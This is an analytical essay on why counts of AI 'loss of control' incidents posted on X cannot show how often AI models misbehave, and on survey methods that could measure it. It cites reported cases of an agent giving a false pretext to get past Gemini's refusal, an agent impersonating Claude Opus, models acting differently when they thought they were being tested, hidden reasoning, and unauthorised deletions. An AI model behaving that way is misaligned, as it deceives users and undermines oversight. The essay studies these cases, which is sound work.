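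The larger problem is that the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test can't measure how often the grader wrongly accepts an ordinary post that passed screening. If it wrongly accepted one in 1,000, about 183 of the 895 credible reports would be false. But a constant error rate would not explain the rise. In the first month 31,159 posts passed screening, and in the last month 53,449 did, so about 31 of the first month's 65 incidents and 53 of the last month's 319 would be false. Without those, the increase would be nearly eightfold.

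### What has to happen before an incident counts

An incident enters the count only after a chain of events, so the expected count, leaving aside false alarms and duplicates, is a product:

count = interactions × behaviour rate × share noticed × share posted × share matched by the search × share accepted by the grader

Only the behaviour rate describes the AI model's conduct, and the other terms can change for reasons unrelated to it. People notice a deleted folder more readily than an invented test result. A developer may be unable to post a transcript of confidential work, and the search excludes posts without an image. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, so readers can infer little from the count about how AI models behave with people who use chatbots for company or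 homework.

The count depends on the share of incidents that users notice, which is a particular problem for deception. If a new model lied as often as the old one but more skilfully, fewer users would notice and the count would fall. Researchers who sample through a search box weight posts by how many queries match them, but this would not correct for incidents that nobody posted.

The table shows three combinations of changes that would each multiply the count by 4.9.

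| | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour more frequent | Behaviour less frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions with agents | × 2 | × 1 | × 4 |
| Behaviour rate | × 1 | × 4.9 | × 0.5 |
| Share noticed | × 1.4 | × 1 | × 1.4 |
| Share posted | × 1.75 | × 1 | × 1.75 |
| Share matched and accepted | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Count | × 4.9 | × 4.9 | × 4.9 |

Each of the changes in the first column is plausible for a period in which companies released several new coding agents and stories about rogue agents spread on X. The third column requires faster growth in agent use, but it shows that the count could rise almost fivefold while the models' behaviour improved.

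Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that estimating a model's propensity to scheme would require the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not, "which our methodology cannot provide". They also say the rise could reflect more use of agents or changes in reporting. But elsewhere they suggest the data can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling, which requires the other terms in the product to stay roughly constant. Some press coverage ignored the distinction. Common Dreams reported that AI models were disobeying commands nearly five times as often as in October.

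### What the benchmarks rule out

The researchers' main argument that the rise is more than extra chatter rests on two comparisons from the same platform.

| | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |
| Posts that passed the screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Posts with an AI term and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |

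Chance can't explain the increase in reported incidents. If the incidents were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 3.8 to 6.4. The reported p-value of 5 in a trillion is also evidence only that the number of reports rose, not of why it rose.

The benchmarks weaken some explanations, because all three rows should have grown by similar amounts if X had gained users, or if people had become more hostile to AI or more interested in scheming. The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily counts and found growth of about 47% a month. This fell to roughly 27% after they controlled for the number of posts in the other two rows, which is still an increase by a factor of about 2.6 between the first month and the last.

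However, both benchmarks measure how much people talk about AI, not how much they use agents. The grader rejected more than 99% of the screened posts, so growth in the small group of people who produce credible reports hardly affects the screened total. Suppose that 1,000 of the screened posts in the first month came from developers running agents, and that 6.5% of these, and no other posts, were credible. If the developers' posts rose to 4,900 with the same share credible, while other posts grew 1.6 times, the screened total would grow 1.7 times and the number of incidents 4.9 times. The developers could have posted more because they ran more agents, because a viral story made them look more closely, or because their agents behaved worse.

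The type of evidence could also have changed. Coding agents leave a written log of their actions, and a screenshot of that log can raise a report's score from 4 to 5 even if the behaviour is no worse. Three-quarters of incidents have the lowest passing score, so a small improvement in documentation could noticeably raise the count. The researchers could check this by publishing the monthly number of posts at each score, including 3 and 4.

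A better benchmark would be developers' reports about the same agents that are unrelated to scheming, such as screenshots of crashes. If crash reports also rose 4.9-fold, heavier use would be the likely explanation. If they only doubled, the models' behaviour or a specific interest in scheming would have to explain the rest. Developers could also publish the number of agent sessions each month. Even then, the rate per session could rise because sessions had become longer, giving agents more opportunities to misbehave.

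### The figures for summer 2026

OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Observatory counted over 300 incidents in July, nearly double the June count. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes the July count as a record, but that count looks less dramatic when compared with the earlier data.

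| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | Just over 150 | About 5 |
| July 2026 | Over 300 | About 10 |

July may have been a record for a calendar month, but its daily rate was about the same as in February and March. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026. If that total runs to the end of July, there were roughly 200 to 300 a month from mid-March to the end of May. So the count seems to have levelled off or declined in spring, dropped in June and then recovered, assuming the Observatory did not change its methods. If the growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had about 1,900 incidents.

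Agent use is unlikely to have shrunk between March and July, so the fall in reports probably has another cause. Models may have misbehaved less often, or people may have stopped posting about behaviour that no longer surprised them. The count therefore doesn't establish that models improved in the spring, and for the same reason the winter's rise doesn't establish that they were getting worse.

The Observatory also says that a growing proportion of incidents are severe. This proportion is more informative than the raw count because a general increase in use or posting would raise mild and severe cases alike, leaving the proportion unchanged. But if users lost interest in posting about minor disobedience, the proportion of severe cases would rise even if the models hadn't changed.

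### What reports can establish without a denominator

The strongest defence of the Observatory is that one authentic case is enough to prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Critics of scheming research have argued that its experiments push models into misbehaving. The Observatory's reports include two cases of deception in situations that nobody had designed to produce it. In one, Google's Gemini model refused to help an agent with a video transcription, so the agent reworded its request to say that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. In the other, an agent failed to start the Claude Opus model its user had asked for and pretended to be that model for seven hours.

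The strength of such proof depends on the evidence behind it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a user can fake a screenshot but not the contents of a shared chat link. They also caution that the most harmful cases, such as deleted databases, may have happened because a model misunderstood its instructions.

Reports can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In several cases, a model wrongly decided that a real user was testing it and changed its answer accordingly. In another, a screenshot appeared to show Claude hiding its reasoning from the separate model that summarises it for users. The researchers could not verify the screenshot, so it is a reason to test for this behaviour but does not establish that it happened.

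Medicine has long used unverified reports in this way. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after doctors linked the drug thalidomide to severe birth defects, and patients can now use it to report suspected side effects. The researchers cite the scheme as a precedent. Regulators investigate when they see a cluster of reports, and use trials or medical records to find out how common the side effect is. Sales figures give them some idea of how many people took the drug, but the Observatory has no equivalent figure.

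Drug regulators do compare reports with each other. The proportional reporting ratio is

(share of reports about this drug that mention the side effect) ÷ (the same share for all other drugs)

The Observatory could do the same for AI products. Suppose 60 of 200 reports about one coding agent involve deleted data, compared with 80 of 800 reports about all the others. The ratio is 30% ÷ 10%, or 3, which would justify a closer look at that agent. The number of users cancels out, because it affects all reports about the product equally. But the agent may have fewer faults of other kinds, or one famous deletion may have encouraged its users to report similar cases, so the ratio doesn't show that the agent deletes data three times as often.

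The Observatory's other advantage is speed, since it can in principle detect a post within minutes, while AI incident databases may take weeks or months to add a case. If reports about one product jump the day after an update but reports about rival products do not, the developer has good reason to check its logs immediately, whatever the true rate is.

### What incident databases count

Most incident databases rely on news stories and submissions, so they also lack a denominator, but they miss different incidents. Atherton (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, added incidents 1153 to 1253 in August to October 2025, or about 34 a month. By late September 2026 the database had reached number 1697, which implies about 41 a month since then. Some of these incidents were already old when the editors added them, so the rate depends partly on how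 fast the editors work. Incident 1697 concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her partners, which is misuse by a person and would not count as scheming. MIT, which uses an AI classifier to chart trends in this database, warns that the data depend on what the public and experts submit.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. They take this as a sign that news stories under-represent technical failures, which seems right. But databases also differ in what they count as an entry. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the whole study, with its nearly 700 cases, as a single entry. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a hand-picked list of cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, has 44 entries, 25 of which involve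 both deception and exceeding the agent's permitted scope. These counts are closer to the 30 incidents that scored at least 7 on the Observatory's scale than to its total of 698.

Choosing a different substitute denominator can reverse the trend. The OECD says AI incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The Observatory's incidents rose as a share of posts about AI. These results don't conflict, because each is a count of reports divided by a different measure of how much people write about AI.

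### A base rate from developers' logs

Under a 2025 proposal, AI developers would search their own records for scheming, which would avoid most of the reporting chain. They would start with internal use of their models, where privacy is easier to manage, and collect at least a million records of complete tasks or conversations. Staff would use about 10,000 of these to refine classifiers. Some classifiers would look for words such as "sabotage", which one OpenAI model often wrote when it schemed in tests, and others would be cheap AI models with written instructions. The base rate would be the share of all records that contain scheming.

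The proposal's author guessed that scheming might occur in about one in 10,000 ordinary uses, having earlier expected about one in a million. A million random records would contain about 100 cases at the higher rate but only about one at the lower rate. A hundred cases would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, if the classifiers found them all. People would need to read everything the classifiers flagged, to remove false alarms, and a random sample of the rest, to look for missed cases.

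In this design, the number of interactions is known, and finding an incident doesn't depend on a user noticing it and posting about it. If the records include the model's reasoning, graders may also find deceptions that succeeded. The proposal counts only covert behaviour, so its rate would not be comparable with the Observatory's broader count unless developers also recorded open disobedience.

Developers have since begun to search such records on a large scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. That is many times the Observatory's total for the year, though the episodes may include tests and behaviour that the Observatory would not count. To turn this count into a rate, the companies would need to publish how many records they searched and how they chose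 those records. A rate from a company's internal use would still not apply to its customers, who give their agents different tasks and permissions.

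## Methods for hard-to-reach populations: respondent-driven sampling and its test in Uganda

Health officials may want to know how many of a city's sex workers have HIV, but they have no list of sex workers to sample from. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, calls a population hidden when it has no sampling frame and publicly admitting membership could put its members at risk. In an ordinary survey, few members of such a group respond, and those who do may not answer honestly. Heckathorn proposed that members of the group recruit one another while the researchers record who recruited whom.

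### Seeds, coupons and contacts

In respondent-driven sampling, researchers start with a few members of the group, called seeds, whom they usually choose for convenience. They interview each seed and give them a few numbered coupons to pass on to others in the group. Anyone who brings in a coupon is interviewed and usually gets coupons too. People earn a reward for taking part and for each person they recruit. A survey in Uganda's capital, *Burden and characteristics of HIV infection among female sex workers in Kampala*, began with nine seeds and three coupons per recruit. So many coupons came back that the researchers soon cut the number to two, and later to one. In the survey for *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda*, recruitment dropped after police arrested gay rights activists, and again after they arrested other men they alleged were gay. Only 455 of 1,706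 coupons came back.

People who know many others in the group are more likely to be handed a coupon. In 2008, Volz and Heckathorn, in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, used the mathematics of random walks to correct for this. Let dᵢ be person i's number of contacts in the group, and D the sum of these numbers over everyone. Suppose a coupon is with person j with probability dⱼ/D, and that j passes it to a randomly chosen contact. Each contact of person i then hands it to i with probability dⱼ/D × 1/dⱼ = 1/D. Person i has dᵢ such contacts, so the coupon reaches i with probability dᵢ/D. These probabilities therefore stay the same from one step to the next, and a long chain settles into them whoever the seed was. The estimate is

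estimated prevalence = (Σ yᵢ / dᵢ) ÷ (Σ 1 / dᵢ), both summed over the recruits

This is the Hájek estimator with the number of contacts in place of the inclusion probability. Suppose a survey recruits 60 people with 20 contacts each and 40 people with 5 contacts each, and that 30 people in the first group and 4 in the second are infected. The raw share infected is 34%, and the weighted share is (30/20 + 4/5) ÷ (60/20 + 40/5), or 21%.

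The weights are correct only if people report their number of contacts accurately and recruit from those contacts at random. Contacts must be mutual, so that either person could have recruited the other, and the network must connect nearly everyone in the group. The theory also assumes that a person can enter the sample more than once, which real surveys don't allow, so the sample has to be small relative to the group. Volz and Heckathorn argue that non-random recruitment doesn't bias the estimates if it is unrelated to the number of contacts and to whatever the survey measures.

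### The test in rural Uganda

Researchers can rarely check these estimates, because nobody knows the true figures for a hidden group. *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling* (McCreesh, Frost and colleagues, 2012) therefore tested the method on a group that a health study already covered in full, the 2,402 male heads of household in 25 villages in rural Uganda. The researchers started with ten seeds and offered soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar. In 54 days they recruited 927 men, including the seeds.

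The table compares the recruits with all 2,402 men, before and after weighting by the number of contacts.

| | All men | Recruits | Recruits, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 to 29 | 20.2% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| Aged 50 or over | 29.7% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Highest socioeconomic group | 25.7% | 17.9% | 17.0% |
| Catholic | 59.8% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| Number of sexual partners unknown | 31.6% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
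| Known to be HIV-positive | 6.3% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

The recruits resembled the population in many ways but included too few young men and too few better-off men. Weighting made five of the six figures for these groups worse. McCreesh and colleagues also tried an older estimator that accounts for which subgroups recruit from which, and repeated the analysis on the first 250 recruits. Weighting improved only 31% to 37% of the figures, depending on the estimator and sample size.

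The number of contacts affected recruitment, as the theory predicts. Recruits reported knowing 12.1 other household heads on average, compared with 9.2 for all the men. Age and wealth also mattered. In later interviews, villagers explained that some older men didn't regard young unmarried men as heads of household, and that the rewards meant more to poorer men. Young men did not have markedly fewer contacts, so weighting by contacts could not make up for their absence. The men's reports of whom they knew were also unreliable, since recruiters had named only 30% of their recruits as contacts when first interviewed. The sample of 927 men was large, at 39% of the population, but the estimates from 250 recruits were no better.

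The 95% intervals contained the true value only 50% to 74% of the time. For the older estimator with the full sample, 36 of 52 intervals contained it (69%), but this overstates how well the method worked, because 25 of the 52 were for the share of men living in each village, and many of those were very wide (one ran from 0.2% to 36.7%). By the published figures, 23 of the 25 village intervals contained the true value, but only 13 of the other 27 did. Some of the failures occurred because men whose HIV status was unknown, who had often refused earlier surveys, tended to avoid this one too, which automatically made the estimated share known to be HIV-negative too high.

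The Uganda test was a single survey, so it can't show how the estimates would vary if someone repeated it. It was also a fairly easy case, because heads of household have no reason to hide. McCreesh and colleagues conclude that respondent-driven sampling is a form of convenience sampling, though it may be better than other forms.

### When each recruit depends on the last

Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, studied the variation by simulating samples from 85 real social networks, one of people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs and 84 of pupils in American schools. They drew 10,000 samples of 500 people from each network, under conditions that met all the theory's assumptions.

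The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but they varied widely from sample to sample. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, so a sample of 500 recruits was typically about as precise as a random sample of 45 people in Colorado Springs or 85 in the schools. All 91 studies in a review the paper cites had assumed a design effect below 2.5. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value a median of 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

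The variation is large because people tend to know others like themselves. A chain that enters a circle of drug injectors may stay there for several steps, and each new recruit then adds little information. Chains also grow at different rates. In the Ugandan survey, four of the ten seeds led to 77% of the recruits.

Goel and Salganik found that weighting made little difference for most traits, but it helped when a trait was related to how many contacts a person had. For drug dealing, sex work and unemployment in Colorado Springs, it reduced the typical error by 6 to 13 percentage points.

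Chain recruitment also undermines design-based inference. Handcock and Gile (2010), in *Modeling Social Networks from Sampled Data*, explain that a person's chance of selection often depends on relationships that the researchers haven't observed. Suppose researchers select each person in a group with probability 1%, then add all the contacts of those selected. Someone with nine contacts has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of entering the sample, because the first draw could pick that person or any of the nine. If the researchers also add the contacts' contacts, the probability is still 9.6% if the nine know only one another and this person. But if each of the nine has eight other contacts, all different, selecting any of 82 people would bring this person in, and the probability is 56%. The researchers can't tell which figure is right without interviewing the nine.

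Respondent-driven sampling avoids this difficulty by assuming that people pass on coupons at random, which is a model of how they behave. Each respondent is weighted by one over their number of contacts. The probabilities behind these weights come from the model and were not chosen by the researchers, as they would be for design weights. Handcock and Gile point out that using a model to estimate the probabilities gives up much of the advantage of design-based inference.

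### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a group from the overlap between two incomplete lists of its members. Apodaca, Doshi and colleagues (2019), in *Capture-Recapture Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, applied it to hidden groups in 11 Ugandan towns, because most of the country's urban centres had no estimates of their size. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first estimates the share of the whole group that the first list covers. This gives

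estimated total = length of first list × length of second list ÷ number on both

Suppose that journalists compiled a separate list of 100 incidents from the same period as the Loss of Control Observatory's 698, and that 20 of the 100 were also on the Observatory's list. The Observatory's list would then cover about 20% of all incidents, and the estimated total would be 698 × 100 ÷ 20 = 3,490. The 20% is uncertain, and its Wilson interval gives a total of roughly 2,400 to 5,200 incidents.

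Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because journalists find stories on X. Journalists listed 20 of the 698 incidents on the first list, or 2.9%. If being on that list doubled an incident's chance of being on the second, they would have listed about 1.4% of the incidents missing from the first list. The 80 incidents that only journalists listed would then be 1.4% of about 5,580, for a total of about 6,280 incidents. If journalists instead avoided stories that had already spread on X, and being on the first list halved the chance, the total would be about 2,090. We can't tell from the two lists alone which of these is right. Errors in matching also affect the estimate. If the reviewers had overlooked five matches and the true overlap were 25, the first calculation would give 2,792 instead of 3,490.

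All these totals include only incidents that could have appeared on at least one of the lists. They leave out deceptions that no user noticed, because those could not appear on either list.

### Asking people about the people they know

In the network scale-up method, researchers ask a random sample of the general public about their acquaintances. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2016) describes the basic version. If respondents together know 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom inject drugs, the estimated share of the population that injects drugs is 5%. Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers also ask about groups of known size, such as widowers. If widowers are 1% of the population and the average respondent knows two, that respondent knows about 200 people.

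The basic method assumes that people who inject drugs are spread evenly across everyone's acquaintances, that respondents know which of their acquaintances inject, and that they remember them all. When people hide their drug use from colleagues, the second assumption fails and the estimate is too low.

Feehan and Salganik correct for this by also interviewing members of the hidden group. Each time a respondent reports knowing a person who injects drugs, that person is being reported once, so

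size of hidden group = total number of reports ÷ average number of people who would report each member

For example, suppose a survey suggests that a city's million adults would together make 400,000 reports of knowing someone who injects drugs. If the average adult knows 200 people, the basic method gives 400,000 ÷ 200 = 2,000 people who inject. If interviews with people who inject show that, on average, only 50 adults know that a given person injects, the corrected estimate is 400,000 ÷ 50 = 8,000.

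The correction adjusts for secrecy and smaller social circles, but it needs a sample of the hidden group in which members' relative chances of selection are known. Respondent-driven sampling is a common way to reach such a group, and its errors would carry over into the corrected estimate. The corrected method also assumes that nobody wrongly reports an acquaintance as injecting drugs. False reports make the estimate too high, unless the researchers can measure how common they are and adjust for them.

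### Applying these methods to AI models

Respondent-driven sampling relies on participants to recruit people they know, so it can't sample conversations with an AI model. It could sample users, such as people who keep a romantic relationship with a chatbot secret, but they would have to know others who do the same, and many probably don't. Users of ordinary chatbots are numerous enough for researchers to find in a random sample of the public.

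A scale-up survey is easier to adapt. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults how many people they know whose AI agent deleted something without permission in the past month. If each respondent knows 200 people, a survey of 1,000 covers about 200,000 acquaintances, though many will be counted more than once. The researchers would then ask people who had experienced a deletion how many acquaintances they had told. If they had told an average of 4 out of 200, respondents would hear of only 2% of cases among their acquaintances. A single famous deletion could also produce many false reports from people who had only read about it. Like the Observatory's count, the estimate would exclude any deletion the user failed to notice.

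### People who donate their chat logs

Grading conversations directly avoids relying on what users notice, and some researchers have persuaded users to donate theirs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) asked participants to obtain their ChatGPT histories using their right of access under European data protection law. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 and 1.7 in two other collections. Researchers can also survey the donors. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked the histories of 766 people to their responses to a depression questionnaire, and 195 of them gave answers suggesting at least moderate symptoms.

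*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used donated logs to estimate how often a model gives risky answers. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. An AI grader found a high-risk answer in 21% to 26% of these conversations, depending on the country. Between 52% and 62% of users had received at least one such answer. When the grader was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

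These figures depend heavily on the grader, which was not a clinician. One of the researchers read a sample of conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that the grader had flagged, but knowing they were flagged may have made faults easier to find. The donors came from Clickworker, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the rates describe people willing to sell their histories rather than all users in each country.

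Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied user behaviour rather than model behaviour. They asked how often paid participants on Prolific, a research recruitment website, get ChatGPT to answer for them. They matched donated ChatGPT histories to the times when each person was working on a study, and found AI assistance in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.00%).

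The 95% interval was 0.72% to 1.32%, about 13 times as wide as it would have been had the submissions been independent. The design effect was therefore about 170, so the 712,930 submissions gave only about as much precision as 4,200 independent ones. Just 21 of the 408 donors accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The study also suggests that surveys alone could miss much of the AI use on studies. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate sample of Prolific workers directly, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. An indirect method that hides individual answers gave 14%, while the share among donors, measured from their logs, was 68%. The groups differ, since the donors all used ChatGPT weekly and had made about 1,750 submissions each. False flags could also inflate the 68%. Donors had used ChatGPT during an average of 31 submissions each. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of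 such submissions, a donor with 31 of them who never used AI to answer would have an 80% chance of at least one false flag. Even so, the gap is large enough that a panel should not rely on self-reports alone.

Many people refuse to donate their data. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can't get enough data?*, report that typically no more than 25% of survey respondents donate data from online platforms when asked at the end of the survey. Rates for chatbot logs are similar. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and obtained chats from about a fifth of them.

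| Study | People who could have donated | Donors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, ChatGPT histories | 2,884 eligible Prolific workers | 767 | 27% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, Prolific records | The 767 earlier donors | 425 | 55% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI chats | 1,131 survey participants | 237 | 21% |

Only 15% of the eligible Prolific workers donated both kinds of record, and all of them had already signed up for paid research. Sehgal and colleagues found that the 425 second-round donors used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 earlier donors who did not return. This is reassuring about the second round, but the comparison does not cover the 2,117 eligible people who never donated a ChatGPT history.

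### A probability panel of AI users

A probability panel would replace these volunteers with people chosen at random, for example from a list of addresses. Its members would report incidents and, if they agreed, donate their logs. Using such a panel to study AI misbehaviour is still a proposal, but the donation studies have shown that people can export their histories and that researchers can grade them. The panel's main advantage over a developer's sample is that it can cover several companies' models without their permission.

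Suppose researchers draw one address in 500 and invite one adult from each. The table uses invented consent rates to follow a conversation had by someone who lives with one other adult.

| Step | Chance | How the researchers know it |
|---|---|---|
| They draw the address | 1 in 500 | They set it |
| They choose this adult | 1 in 2 | They set it |
| The adult joins the panel | 20% | They estimate it |
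| The adult donates a log | 25% | They estimate it |
| They draw the conversation | 10 in 200 | They set it |

Multiplying the five chances gives an inclusion probability of 1 in 400,000, so the conversation gets a weight of 400,000. To estimate the share of users who encountered a behaviour, the researchers would grade everything each donor wrote that month. They would then leave the last chance out of the multiplication and give each donor a weight of 20,000.

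Because the two chances are estimated, the inference again depends on a model. The panel helps because researchers have survey answers from the members who refuse to donate. If heavy users donate at a rate of 10% and light users at 40%, weights of 10 and 2.5 correct for the difference. Refusing to donate and failing to finish may also need separate models. *Opting in but not Donating?*, a study of Google Search data during the 2025 German election, modelled willingness to take part and completion as two stages.

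Weighting can't correct for a reason to refuse that the surveys don't measure. If people who had a disturbing conversation donate half as often as otherwise similar people, a behaviour that affects 1 user in 1,000 will appear to affect about 1 in 2,000. Asking for consent before the month begins would help, because members would decide without knowing what the log will contain, but some might then change how they use the model. Sehgal and colleagues partly avoided both problems. Participants donated their ChatGPT histories months before the researchers asked for their Prolific records. In the second consent form, the researchers said they might connect responses to earlier records, but did not specifically mention the ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved this, but vaguer consent is a real drawback when the logs are so personal.

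Logs also contain information about other people, who have not consented to share it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a program that removed names and contact details on the donor's own computer before the upload. A panel could also run the grader on the donor's computer and upload only the counts, but researchers would then find it harder to check the grades.

Some conversations would still have no chance of selection. Members can't donate chats they have deleted, and many could not share logs from a work account. A panel that collected only ChatGPT histories would also miss conversations with other products, and 76.5% of Sehgal and colleagues' donors used another AI service more than once a month.

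For a behaviour that 1 user in 1,000 encounters each month, the panel would need the following number of donors, assuming equal weights and a perfect grader.

| Aim | Expected cases | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one case | 3 | 3,000 |
| Margin of error of 50% of the rate | 15 | 15,400 |
| Margin of error of 20% of the rate | 96 | 96,000 |

With the invented consent rates, only 5% of invited adults would donate, so recruiting 15,400 donors would require 308,000 invitations, or twice as many if only half of adults used the model. A study with 1,252 donors, the number Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had, would find about one case in a month on average, with a 29% chance of finding none. A panel of that size could measure common problems such as poor health advice, but not rare ones.

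Following each donor for longer would reduce the number needed, unless the same users encountered the behaviour every month. If different users encountered it each month, about 1,300 donors followed for a year would provide as much information as 15,400 followed for a month. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's months, the design effect would be 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, and the panel would need about 4,100 donors. Exported histories already go back years, so the researchers would not have to wait for the extra months. But the older conversations would come from earlier models, whose rates might not apply to the current one.
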